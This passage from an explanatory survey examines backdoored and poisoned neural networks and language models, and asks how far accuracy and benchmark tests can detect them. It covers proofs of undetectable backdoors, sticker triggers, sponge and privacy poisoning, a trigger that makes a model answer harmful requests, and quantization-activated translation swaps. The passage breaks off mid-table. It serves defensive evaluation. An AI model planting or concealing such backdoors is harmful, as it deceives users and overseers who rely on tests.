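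Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, cover a much wider range of networks by redefining an honest model as one that has been obfuscated. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is very hard to understand. A provider might legitimately do this to protect a trade secret or private training data. Kalavasis and colleagues assume that honest providers use indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that if two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, no efficient test can distinguish their obfuscated versions.

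This guarantee isn't enough by itself, because a backdoored model and an honest one differ on triggered inputs. Kalavasis and colleagues solve this problem with a lock that depends on a long number stored in the model. In the backdoored model, a standard algorithm generates this number from a short secret seed, and an input opens the lock only if it contains a suitable seed and a valid signature. If the number is replaced with a truly random one, no efficient test can detect the change. A random number of that length almost certainly has no seed, so the lock can never open and the model behaves exactly like the honest one. The obfuscation guarantee then applies, so the backdoored model can be changed into the honest one in two steps, neither of which an efficient test can detect.

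The resulting backdoor is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable, and it works with any training method. But the honest models have to be obfuscated as well, so the proof does not apply if the camera maker downloads a network with ordinary weights. It would apply if the company accepted a model obfuscated in this way to protect the provider's trade secrets. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues consider them far too inefficient for practical use. Kalavasis and colleagues also extend the idea to language models, where the trigger is a message hidden in the wording of an innocent-looking prompt.

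### When more computing power would not help

All these proofs assume that the inspector has limited computing power. The main theorem of Bogdanov and colleagues removes this limit for a certain class of deep networks. In these networks, the first layer multiplies the input, a list of $n$ numbers, by a table of random numbers with $m$ rows and $n$ columns. The result is a shorter list of $m$ numbers, which goes to the remaining layers. If an honest procedure produces the model $M_A$ and the malicious version produces $M_B$, the total variation distance between the two is

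$$\varepsilon = \tilde{O}\left(\sqrt{m/n}\right)$$

The symbol $\tilde{O}$ means that the formula leaves out constant and logarithmic factors.

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two random procedures give to any one event. Let the event be that a model passes some test, and let $p$ be the probability that an honest model passes. Then

$$\Pr(M_B \text{ passes}) \geq \Pr(M_A \text{ passes}) - \varepsilon = p - \varepsilon$$

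The test could be an accuracy threshold, a line-by-line inspection of the weights or any other computation, however long it takes. If 99% of honestly trained models pass and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, at least 98% of backdoored models pass too. This part of the theorem needs no cryptographic assumption.

The theorem has three constraints:

- The first layer is a random Gaussian table that shortens the input, and training leaves it unchanged.
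- The remaining layers roughly preserve distances, so they neither merge points that are well apart nor drive close ones far apart.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

The backdoor itself also differs from those described so far. The trainer first picks a secret list $z$ of plus and minus ones, and then draws the table $\mathbf{A}$ so that $\mathbf{A}z$ is almost zero. For any input $x$,

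$$\mathbf{A}(x + z) = \mathbf{A}x + \mathbf{A}z \approx \mathbf{A}x$$

The later layers receive almost the same numbers for $x$ and $x + z$, so they give almost the same output. Unlike the earlier backdoors, which change the output when the input changes slightly, this key lets its holder find distant inputs with close outputs. Under lattice assumptions, nobody without the key can efficiently find a pair of distant inputs whose outputs are nearly as close. Bogdanov and colleagues warn that such pairs could cause false negatives or false positives in sensitive systems. They also note that an honest trainer could use the key to prove authorship of a model.

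The camera maker's classifier probably does not meet the second constraint. It reduces a picture to a short list of label probabilities, and a layer that shortens its input merges some distant points. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore demonstrated their backdoor on an embedding model, which turns each picture into a long list of numbers for other programs to compare.

The bound is also weak at realistic sizes. Even without the omitted factors, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ requires $n$ to be 10,000 times $m$, so the first layer would have to reduce a 224 by 224 pixel colour image to about 15 numbers. The demonstration used $m = 256$ and $n = 784$, for which $\sqrt{m/n}$ is about 0.57. A distance that large would leave room for a test that usually succeeds. Bogdanov and colleagues leave the actual distance at particular sizes to future work.

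They also show that the bound can't be much better, because a simple test achieves an advantage of about $\sqrt{m/n}$. The inspector squares every number in the first layer and adds up the results. Forcing $\mathbf{A}z$ to be almost zero slightly reduces the variation in each row, so the total tends to be too low. In a 256-by-784 layer, the total averages 200,704 for an honest model and about 256 less for a backdoored one, but honest totals typically vary by about 634, so a single model's total is weak evidence. If a provider had backdoored every model it supplied, however, the average total over about 55 of them would fall three standard errors below the honest value.

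### Attempts to reach practical networks

The demonstration used Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing. A simple classifier that used the embedding model's output labelled about 89% of the test pictures correctly, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models, so the constraints still allowed useful learning. The embedding model's output for a picture of an ankle boot changed less when the researchers altered the picture with the key than when they replaced it with a picture of another ankle boot. To leave room for the alteration, they had to make all the pictures greyer, which lowered accuracy to about 86.5%.

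In separate experiments on a single layer with 100 inputs, Bogdanov and colleagues measured how hard it is to find a substitute for the key. With the key, the size of $\mathbf{A}z$ was a few ten-billionths. Without it, the best of three search algorithms reached 0.03. They estimate the key holder's advantage at a factor of roughly a billion.

Their theorem does not cover such a large advantage. When $\mathbf{A}z$ is this small, the honest and backdoored tables are no longer statistically close, so an inspector with unlimited computing power could tell them apart. A standard check for Gaussian numbers found nothing wrong with a backdoored table. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that no efficient test would detect the backdoor, but they have not proved it.

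Two other papers from 2026 deal with more practical image classifiers. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary and colleagues give an undetectability result for pre-trained image classifiers, based on sparse principal component analysis, along with extensive experiments. The result covers only efficient tests and holds only if the underlying problem is computationally hard. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen and colleagues propose a backdoor in the internal representations of modern classifiers and report that it withstood several defences applied after training. Their evidence for this is experimental, so a defence they did not try could still work.

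### Further training

A user who can't detect a backdoor might hope to remove it by fine-tuning the model. Fine-tuning usually relies on gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. If a small change in a weight would not affect the loss, gradient descent does not adjust that weight.

Most natural versions of the signature backdoor survive further training because the user has no triggered inputs to train on. The signature check rejects every training example, and small changes to its weights don't affect the output, so gradient descent leaves those weights unchanged. The rest of the network can still learn to recognise Swedish signs.

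Goldwasser and colleagues prove more generally that any network has an equivalent, about three times as large, that gradient descent cannot change. The larger network contains three copies of the original and takes a majority vote. A change to a weight in one copy affects at most one vote, so the output stays the same and every gradient is zero. A user would probably notice this extreme version, because fine-tuning would not improve the model. The signature backdoor is harder to notice, since only the part that contains it resists training.

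Goldwasser and colleagues leave open how far their Fourier and ReLU backdoors can survive gradient descent. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that their backdoor survives any further training of the later layers that respects the second constraint, as long as the first layer stays frozen. None of these results covers other changes to a network, such as compressing it for a small device.

### Adding noise to the input

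Goldwasser and colleagues also propose a remedy that doesn't require the user to detect anything. The user adds random noise to an input many times, runs the model on each noisy copy and averages the outputs. Let $\bar{h}(x)$ be this average for a model whose outputs lie between $-1$ and $1$, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise on each number in the input. Then for any two inputs,

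$$|\bar{h}(x) - \bar{h}(x')| \leq \frac{e\sqrt{2}}{\sigma}\,\|x - x'\|$$

An alteration that is small compared with $\sigma$ can therefore change the average only slightly, however maliciously the provider built the model. The noise also hides real detail, which reduces accuracy. The extra error is at most $2L\sigma\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of values in the input and $L$ measures how quickly the correct answer can change from one input to the next. This second bound depends on assumptions about the task, but the user can check directly whether the averaged model is still accurate enough by running the acceptance test with a good private test set.

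To choose $\sigma$, the user needs an upper limit on the size of the trigger. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the user wants to stop any trigger from moving the average by more than 1, which is half its range. For a trigger that changes 100 values by 1/255 each, $\|x - x'\|$ is about 0.04, and the formula requires noise of about 0.15. This makes the picture grainy, but a classifier might still work. For a sticker that changes 400 values by 0.5 each, the distance is 10 and the required noise is about 38 times the whole brightness range. That much noise would obliterate the photograph, and so would the noise required by a formula five times tighter. The remedy therefore suits the nearly invisible alterations in the proofs much better than a sticker on a stop sign.

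An attacker who knows $\sigma$ can also compensate for it by making the trigger larger. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that users could catch large alterations by other means, which is easier when a person reads a loan application than when a camera processes images on the road. Averaging also takes time. By Hoeffding's inequality, the user needs about 740 runs per picture to estimate the average to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, and a dashboard camera has to produce a result before the car reaches the junction.

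### Whether any model can be trusted

The theorems of Goldwasser and colleagues show what a malicious provider could do, but not how many providers do it. They therefore don't establish that nobody can trust a model they did not train, although Goldwasser and colleagues come close to that conclusion when they write that an externally trained network cannot be trusted.

The proofs do show how little a passed test should change the user's mind. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a model has a backdoor after it passes equal the odds beforehand multiplied by

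$$\frac{\Pr(\text{a backdoored model passes})}{\Pr(\text{an honest model passes})}$$

If 99% of honest models pass and the two probabilities differ by at most 0.01, this ratio lies between about 0.99 and 1.01. A user who estimated the risk at one in 1,000 before the test should keep almost exactly the same estimate after the model passes. That risk may be acceptable for a model from a well-known laboratory. For a model from an unknown account, the user has little basis for an initial estimate, and the test does not provide one.

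The proofs also don't imply that every backdoor is undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that attacks based on poisoned training data would often leave statistical traces, which practical detectors look for. An attacker has to use a particular construction to guarantee that a backdoor is undetectable, and each construction depends on conditions that a user can sometimes avoid.

| Backdoor | Source | Networks covered | Tests it escapes | How a user could avoid the conditions |
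|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Goldwasser and colleagues | Any | Efficient black-box tests | Inspect the internals |
| Fourier features | Goldwasser and colleagues | One hidden layer of random cosine features | Efficient white-box tests | Supply the random numbers for training |
| Obfuscated | Kalavasis and colleagues | Any, if honest models are obfuscated too | Efficient white-box tests | Refuse obfuscated models |
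| Statistical | Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks that meet the three constraints | All tests, up to an advantage of $\varepsilon$ | Supply the random first layer |

A user can supply random numbers only when commissioning a model, and would also need proof that the provider had used them, which requires some form of verified training. The camera maker downloaded a finished classifier, so it cannot do this. An ordinary deep classifier with readable weights does not fit the last three rows. The signature proof applies to it fully, so no feasible set of test photographs could rule out a backdoor. It is less settled whether inspecting the weights could. Of the results described here, Choudhary and colleagues' result on pre-trained image classifiers comes closest to the camera maker's case.

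## Experiments with models that pass accuracy tests

Most of the proofs do not apply to ordinary classifiers with readable weights, so the evidence about these classifiers comes mainly from experiments. Researchers put a backdoor in a standard network and measure its clean accuracy and attack success rate. They usually also train a network of the same design without the backdoor, which gives them a reference model that a user lacks.

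The researchers choose the attack, the trigger and the dataset, and they tend to publish attacks that work. Their results show that a harmful model can pass an accuracy test, but users can't infer from them how many of the available models are harmful.

### Handwritten digits

Gu and colleagues ran the original experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Their network without a backdoor labelled 99.5% of the test images correctly. The backdoor's trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner. They checked that this corner is dark in every ordinary image, so no test image could activate the backdoor by accident.

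To insert the backdoor, Gu and colleagues added copies of some training images with the bright pixel and a false label, then trained the network without changing its design. Each network was trained to read one digit as another, such as a 1 as a 5, whenever the pixel was bright. They tried all 90 possible pairs.

On ordinary images, the backdoored networks' error rates were at most 0.17 percentage points higher than the clean network's, and some were slightly lower. On images with the bright pixel, the backdoored networks gave the attacker's label at least 99.91% of the time. In another version of the attack, the trigger made the network label each digit as the next one up. This worked on more than 99% of triggered images, and the network's error rate on ordinary images was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for the clean network.

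These differences are too small to alarm a tester. For a network with 99.5% accuracy and a test of 10,000 images, the standard error, which is the typical size of the random deviation in the score, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.995 \times 0.005}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.0007$$

or 0.07 percentage points. The largest gap, 0.17 points, is about 2.4 standard errors. That might look suspicious in a single network, but it is the worst result from 90. The highest of 90 independent measurements typically lies about 2.5 standard errors above their average, so luck alone could produce a gap of roughly this size. The comparison is only approximate, because the networks shared a test set. Training also involves random choices, so two honest networks would differ a little too.

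A user without the honest network couldn't calculate the gap. She would see a score of about 99.3% or 99.5%, and either would pass a 99% threshold.

### Traffic signs and the scores behind the average

Gu and colleagues then tried a task much closer to the camera maker's. They trained a network to find American traffic signs in photographs taken from a car and sort them into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. They made three backdoored versions, each meant to classify a stop sign with a particular sticker as a speed-limit sign. The stickers were about the size of a Post-it note and showed a yellow square, a bomb or a flower.

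| Accuracy on signs without a sticker (%) | Honest network | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signs | 89.7 | 87.8 | 88.4 | 89.9 |
| Speed-limit signs | 88.3 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 84.7 |
| Warning signs | 91.0 | 93.3 | 91.4 | 93.1 |
| Average | 90.0 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 90.2 |
| **Stop signs with the sticker read as speed limits (%)** | – | 90.3 | 94.2 | 93.7 |

The network with the flower backdoor scored higher on average than the honest one, so no accuracy threshold could have rejected it and accepted the honest one. The network with the bomb backdoor scored 2.9 points lower than the honest one. A user who knew that an honest network gets 90.0% might have questioned that drop, but all four networks would have passed a threshold of 85%.

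Gu and colleagues made most of the triggered images by using software to paste the sticker onto existing photographs. They also photographed a real stop sign with a Post-it note on it, which the network labeled a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This is only one sign, but it shows that the backdoor could work outside the dataset.

Accuracy changed more in some individual classes than on average. With the bomb backdoor, accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. Judging from the averages, these signs made up only about a quarter of the test, so the 12-point drop lowered overall accuracy by about three points. All three backdoored networks lost accuracy on speed-limit signs, the class that the attacker wanted them to assign to stop signs with the trigger. Training on stop signs labeled as speed-limit signs may have made the networks worse at recognizing real speed-limit signs,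 although Gu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

If a test contained 500 speed-limit signs, the standard error of a difference like the bomb network's would be about 2.4 points, so chance would be unlikely to produce a 12-point drop. A careful tester who saw that drop would have reason to look at which signs the network got wrong and to ask the provider about its training data. She still wouldn't know whether there was a trigger or what it was.

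Without a reference model, the same evidence is much weaker, because honestly trained networks can also be more accurate on some classes than on others. Gu and colleagues honestly trained a network on Swedish traffic signs that scored 89.7% on prohibitory signs and only 55.3% on mandatory ones. A low score on one class could mean that the class is hard or that the provider had few examples of it.

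Setting a minimum score for each class is still worthwhile, since the user already has the labels. A minimum of 85% would have rejected all three backdoored networks and accepted the honest one, while 80% would have rejected only the bomb version. But the user has to choose the minimum without seeing this table, and an attacker who expects such a rule can keep adjusting the model until every class passes.

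### Stickers that confuse honest models

In another experiment by Gu and colleagues, the attacker wanted the network to mislabel any sign with a yellow square on it, and any wrong label would do. The backdoored network's accuracy was 86.4% on ordinary signs and 1.3% on signs with the square. The honest network, which served as a control, also did worse on signs with the square, at 82.0% compared with 90.0% without it.

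A sticker can therefore lower a classifier's accuracy by eight points even if the classifier has no backdoor and nobody trained it to recognise the sticker. If the camera maker put yellow notes on some signs and saw accuracy fall, it could not conclude from the fall alone that its classifier had a backdoor. It would need to compare the size of the fall with that of a network known to have no backdoor.

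*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general form of this problem. It is the final report of a multi-year US intelligence research programme on backdoors, which the report calls trojans. The programme found that models often develop "natural" trojans by learning shortcuts from their training data, such as an association between cows and grassy backgrounds. An attacker might exploit such a shortcut much as they would a deliberate trigger. Finding one gives a user good reason to reject the model, but not to accuse the provider of sabotage.

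### A backdoor that survives retraining

A user who fine-tunes a downloaded model can test it again on her own task and data. To see whether a backdoor would show up at this stage, Gu and colleagues first trained a backdoored classifier of American signs, as a malicious provider would. They then adapted it to five categories of Swedish signs, as a user would, keeping the layers that detect shapes and retraining the last three layers from scratch on photographs without stickers.

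The resulting Swedish classifier got 74.9% of ordinary signs right, compared with 72.7% for one adapted in the same way from a clean American network. A user comparing the two would therefore have preferred the backdoored classifier. When the signs carried the trigger, accuracy fell to 61.6% for the backdoored classifier and 70.2% for the clean one. Some of the backdoor remained even though the user had introduced no triggered images and had replaced the entire final part of the network.

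This backdoor was much weaker than the original, because the classifier still read most triggered signs correctly. Gu and colleagues had compared the network's internal activity with and without the trigger and found groups of neurons that responded only when the trigger was present. To strengthen the backdoor, they amplified the input to these neurons before handing over the American network, then repeated the user's retraining.

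| Amplification | Accuracy on ordinary Swedish signs (%) | Accuracy on triggered Swedish signs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9 | 61.6 |
| 10 times | 71.3 | 49.7 |
| 20 times | 68.3 | 45.1 |
| 100 times | 59.4 | 30.8 |

Here the acceptance test limited the strength of the backdoor but did not prevent it. A user who required 70% accuracy on Swedish signs would have rejected the networks with 20-fold and 100-fold amplification but accepted the one with 10-fold amplification, which misclassified about half of the signs with the trigger.

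### Backdoors without any training

The attacker controlled the training in these experiments, but Hong, Carlini and Kurakin showed in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) that an attacker can add a backdoor without that control. They directly changed some of the weights in trained networks, using a small number of sample images to see what each change did. This attack doesn't require the original training data, so anyone who can download a model could modify it and pass it on.

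The experiments covered four image tasks, including handwritten digits and the faces of public figures, with four network designs. In every case, at least 96% of triggered images got the attacker's label, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than three percentage points. The trigger had to be adapted to the model. A small square in the corner of a photograph had little effect on the face classifier, because no face ever appeared there in training, so a watermark was used instead.

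A user who knew the original model's score could notice a loss of nearly three points, because it exceeds the 1.4-point margin of error on 10,000 images. But a user who knew which model the file came from could also compare the file with the original, which would reveal any change. If the attacker uploads the altered model under a new name, the user has neither the original file nor its score for comparison.

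Hong and colleagues argue that no defence against such changes will be complete, because an attacker who knows how a defence works can adjust the weights to avoid it. They compare the problem to automatically finding malicious fragments in compiled software. This is an argument by analogy, and their experiments support only the narrower claim that their method got past several existing defences.

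### A model that drains the battery

Accuracy also doesn't measure harms unrelated to wrong labels, such as the energy a model uses, which matters a great deal on a phone or a battery-powered sensor.

Much of the arithmetic in a neural network is multiplication by zero, because a common type of neuron outputs zero whenever its input is negative. Some chips save energy by skipping these multiplications. In *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) cite figures showing that one phone chip becomes roughly three times as efficient when three quarters of a network's weights are zero.

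Sponge poisoning takes this saving away. The malicious provider trains the network to label images correctly and also to produce as few zeros as possible:

$$\min_{\Theta} \left[\, \sum_{i} \mathcal{L}(F_\Theta(x_i), z_i) - \lambda \sum_{i \in P} E_\Theta(x_i) \right]$$

The first sum is the ordinary training loss. In the second, $E_\Theta(x_i)$ is approximately the number of neurons with a non-zero output for image $x_i$. $P$ is the part of the data that the attacker uses to waste energy, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the attacker gives to that goal. The first sum still rewards correct labels, so accuracy can stay high, although Wang and colleagues found that it declined when $\lambda$ was large.

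Wang and colleagues tested two compact mobile networks on two phone chips. Each phone started with a full battery and classified the same images repeatedly, in flight mode and with the screen dimmed. On the newer chip, an unpoisoned MobileNetV3 network used 16% of the battery, while the two most strongly poisoned versions used 20% and 21%. Poisoning raised the battery use of the other network, MobileNetV2, from 16% to 20%. On the older chip, which has less hardware for skipping calculations, the differences were smaller and they could not draw a firm conclusion.

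The evidence for delay is weaker than the title suggests. On the newer chip, the poisoned versions of MobileNetV3 finished the main part of the run about 9 to 13% sooner than the unpoisoned one. The poisoned MobileNetV2 was slower by less than half a percent on the newer chip and by about 4% on the older one. The battery figures are coarse because the phone reports whole percentages. A second method of measuring power on the newer chip found no increase for MobileNetV2. The experiment gives reasonable grounds for concern about energy use but little reason to worry about speed.

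A user can check for sponge poisoning by measuring energy per image on the device that will run the model, in a run long enough for the device to heat up. On a workstation, she can measure the share of neurons that output zero while the model processes ordinary test photographs. Any reasonable set of photographs will do, because sponge poisoning affects every input and doesn't need a trigger as a backdoor does. She needs an unpoisoned network of the same design to know what is normal, but she can probably find or train one for a widely used design like MobileNet.

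### A model that exposes later training data

A privacy backdoor harms the people whose data the user adds afterwards. Suppose a hospital downloads a language model, fine-tunes it on patient records and lets outsiders query the result. An attacker who already has someone's record could try to infer from the model's answers whether that record was in the hospital's data, which could reveal that the person was a patient there. This is called membership inference, and it works because a model usually fits its training examples slightly better than similar examples outside the training set.

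In *Privacy Backdoors*, Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024) increased this difference by altering the model before the victim downloaded it. They made image models perform unusually badly on a set of target examples. Fine-tuning then improved performance sharply on the targets in the victim's data and much less on the others. For language models, they did the reverse and made the model memorise the targets. Fine-tuning then reinforced memorisation of the targets in the victim's data, while memorisation of the others weakened.

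They measured how many of the true members an attacker could identify while wrongly accusing only 1% of non-members:

| Victim's fine-tuning data | Members identified, ordinary model (%) | Members identified, poisoned model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 18.8 | 50.3 |
| Text with sample personal records | 4.9 | 87.4 |
| Hospital notes with invented patients | 2.4 | 93.3 |

The usual quality checks gave almost no sign of the poisoning. The poisoned image model had 61.5% accuracy on ImageNet before fine-tuning, compared with 63.4% for the ordinary one, and the two were within 0.2 points of each other afterward. For the text with personal records, the poisoned and ordinary models had the same error on held-out text to two decimal places. The poisoned medical model leaked more than the ordinary one but had lower error on held-out text, both before and after fine-tuning, so a hospital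 comparing them on that measure would have chosen the poisoned model.

Some conditions in the experiments favoured the attacker. In the test with sample personal records, each record appeared ten times in the victim's data, which makes memorisation easier. Most of the language tests also used a small model with 125 million weights, although the attack worked on larger ones too. Storing the fine-tuned model at 4-bit precision, as an edge developer might, reduced the share of records the attacker identified from 87.4% to 15.0%. The share was 4.5% for an ordinary model at the same precision. The compression also made the poisoned model noticeably worse at predicting text.

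To detect this harm, a user has to measure leakage directly. She could write fictitious records, include half of them in the fine-tuning data, and check how well a membership test distinguishes the two halves. Repeating this with a base model from another source would show whether the leakage was unusual. The attacker would not have targeted her records, but this may not matter, because Wen and colleagues found that an attacker could also identify 66.4% of similar records that the attacker hadn't targeted. Wen and colleagues call for more validation of pre-trained models and recommend that developers publish checksums so that users can recognise altered copies, but they did not test any method of detection.

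### One false fact in a language model

The usual acceptance test for a language model is a benchmark, a standard set of questions or tasks with known answers. A language model can respond to far more kinds of input than a traffic-sign classifier, so any benchmark covers a smaller share of what it might do.

In *PoisonGPT* (2023), Huynh and Hardouin of the security company Mithril Security used an existing editing technique to change one fact in GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. When asked who first set foot on the moon, the altered model answered Yuri Gagarin. They uploaded it to Hugging Face under an account name that matched EleutherAI's except for one missing letter.

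They then tested both versions on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language, and the scores differed by 0.1 percentage points. This is weak evidence for their claim that benchmarks can hardly detect such edits, because they reported only one benchmark and it has nothing to do with space history. Arithmetic supports the claim better. If a general-knowledge benchmark had 10,000 questions and one was about the first person on the moon, the edit would lower the score by 0.01 percentage points.

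PoisonGPT is a much cruder threat than a backdoor with a secret trigger, because anyone who asked the obvious question would have noticed the error. Huynh described it as "mostly an educational example with little impact", according to a press report in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms involving AI. The company was also promoting its own product for certifying where models come from. Even so, the demonstration illustrates that a benchmark can detect a false fact only if it includes a question about that fact.

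### How few poisoned documents are enough

Huynh and Hardouin edited the model themselves, but a provider can also pick up a backdoor unknowingly by training on web text that an attacker has published. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which for a large model would mean millions of documents.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a collaboration between the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained language models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. The larger models got proportionally more text, as is common practice. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each poisoned document contained a trigger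 phrase followed by gibberish. They repeated every combination three times and trained 72 models in all.

With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger phrase and produced normal text without it. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it.

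For the largest model, the 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If all the documents had been as long as the poisoned ones, about one in 620,000 would have been poisoned. In that case, a provider who read 10,000 documents chosen at random would have less than a 2% chance of finding a poisoned one.

To see whether the result depended on gibberish, Souly and colleagues also trained an existing model to switch from English to German after a trigger. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. When they tried phrases that looked similar to the trigger, the model usually carried on in English, so a tester who guessed nearly the right phrase would probably have seen nothing unusual.

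In the next experiment, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which normally refuses harmful requests, to comply when a request contained the trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success. The model still refused harmful requests without the trigger, and they report that it did about as well on standard benchmarks as a model fine-tuned without poisoned data. An honest provider who ran those benchmarks would have had no reason to withhold the model.

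It is less clear whether such a backdoor would reach users of a commercial model. After pre-training, developers train a model further to make it helpful and safe, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pre-training would survive this. When they continued training the language-switching model on clean text, the backdoor gradually weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had inserted it. They describe earlier findings as inconclusive. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), the best-known study of language-model backdoors that persist through safety training, found that they were more likely to persist in larger models. But those backdoors were not inserted during pre-training, so the result may not apply to backdoors that were.

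In its own account of the study, Anthropic adds that the pattern may not hold for models larger than 13 billion weights or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code. It also argues that the attacker's main difficulty is getting any particular page into a developer's training data, rather than the number of documents needed. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. The provider also has an advantage, because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned text first, and the provider can then inspect both the data and the finished model.

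A user who receives only the finished model has at best half of that advantage. Reese and colleagues consider the problem unsolved for large language models. The number of possible inputs is enormous, and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation, which a tester could not find by trying a list of suspicious words.

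## What can change between the test and the device

The camera maker measured its 97% on a workstation, using the unmodified classifier from the repository. Its cameras run a compressed and converted version on another company's chip, and the compression, the conversion and the chip can each change the classifier's behaviour. The company would have to test that version on the chip to know whether the 97% still holds for its customers.

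### How compression merges different models

A downloaded model usually stores each weight as a 32-bit number. Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest of a much smaller set of values, at most 256 of them at 8 bits and 16 at 4 bits. In the simplest version, a weight $w$ becomes

$$\hat{w} = s \cdot \text{round}(w/s)$$

where $s$ is the step between neighbouring values. Suppose $s = 0.1$. A weight of 0.26 becomes $0.1 \times \text{round}(2.6) = 0.3$, and a weight of 0.34 becomes $0.1 \times \text{round}(3.4) = 0.3$. Every other weight between 0.25 and 0.35 also becomes 0.3, so the compressed file doesn't reveal which of them the original contained.

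This loss matters if the original weights lead to different answers. For example, a classifier might multiply its input by a single weight and report a stop sign if the result is above 2.8. For an input of 10, a weight of 0.26 gives 2.6 and no stop sign, while a weight of 0.34 gives 3.4 and a stop sign. Compression turns both weights into 0.3, so both models then give 3.0 and report a stop sign. A company that tested the 0.26 model only before compression would have seen no stop sign, but the model it shipped would report one.

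Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, prove a general version of this point. They show that a quantization method can turn full-precision models that behave differently into the same compressed model. The compressed model must then behave differently from at least one of the originals, so passing a test at full precision does not certify the compressed model.

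Compressing a model from an honest provider usually does little harm, because the rounding errors are small and tend to cancel out. If the weights are rounded to the nearest 0.1, none changes by more than 0.05. The sum of 10,000 such errors is typically about 3 in size if their signs are random, but it can reach 500 if they all have the same sign. A malicious provider can choose weights whose rounding errors add up instead of cancelling out.

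Lower precision leaves more room for this. If the largest weight in a layer is 1.27, a common rule sets the step at 0.01 for 8 bits and about 0.18 for 4 bits.

### Translations that change after compression

In *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021), Hong, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues demonstrated backdoors in image classifiers that activate when the model is compressed. Egashira, Vero and colleagues extended the idea to language models in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024). Dardini and colleagues applied it to NLLB-200 and M2M100, two translation models originally from Meta with just over a billion weights each. They altered the models so that, once compressed, they would swap friend and foe when translating military messages from English into Ukrainian. For example, a target identified as allied in the English message would be identified as an enemy in the Ukrainian translation.

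They tested each model at full precision and under two common quantization methods. One stores most weights at 8 bits and keeps unusually large values at higher precision. The other, NF4, uses 16 values spaced more closely near zero, where most weights lie. They measured ordinary translation quality with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many words and phrases it shares with a reference translation.

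| Model | Version | BLEU | Friend-foe terms inverted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200 | Full precision | 22.87 | 0.00 |
| NLLB-200 | 8-bit | 17.32 | 55.96 |
| NLLB-200 | 4-bit (NF4) | 17.17 | 82.27 |
| M2M100 | Full precision | 33.42 | 0.00 |
| M2M100 | 8-bit | 27.13 | 83.32 |
| M2M100 | 4-bit (NF4) | 31.30 | 85.02 |

At full precision, neither model inverted any terms. The 4-bit version of M2M100 inverted 85.02% of the terms, yet its BLEU score was about two points lower, so a user who required a score of 30 would have accepted it. The other three compressed versions lost between five and seven points, which a careful user might have noticed. These results don't include an untampered model compressed in the same way, so it isn't clear how much of the drop in score came from compression alone.

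A language model wrote the 1,000 messages in the friend-foe test from military templates, and the training messages came from the same process. Dardini and colleagues warn that this regularity may have made the swap easier to learn than it would be with real messages. They also ran each experiment only once. In a separate experiment, the 8-bit version of NLLB-200 inverted 83.99% of the terms instead of 55.96%, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. But at full precision the rate was zero, and that difference is much too large to be due to chance.

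That separate experiment measured how well an attack prepared for the 8-bit quantization method works when the user chooses a 4-bit method instead. NLLB-200 still inverted 46.33% of the terms under NF4, but only 5.12% under the other two 4-bit methods. M2M100 inverted 86.44% at 8 bits but only 5% to 7% under all three 4-bit methods. An outsider who uploads a model to a public repository can't know which method each user will choose, so an unusual choice offers some protection, though not against an insider who knows how the company builds its products.

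### Image classifiers at three precisions

Once compressed, the translation models needed no special input to misbehave. The image classifiers in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (Evans and Tanner, 2026) misbehave only when the user has compressed the model and the picture has a white square in one corner. Evans and Tanner repeated the 2021 experiment on four network designs and two public datasets: CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small pictures, and the harder Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200. Each cell in the table gives clean accuracy followed by attack success rate, averaged over five runs.

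| Dataset and network | 32 bits (%) | 8 bits (%) | 4 bits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 83.5 / 14.8 | 82.2 / 91.8 | 76.1 / 78.2 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 92.6 / 11.0 | 92.1 / 85.7 | 86.3 / 88.7 |
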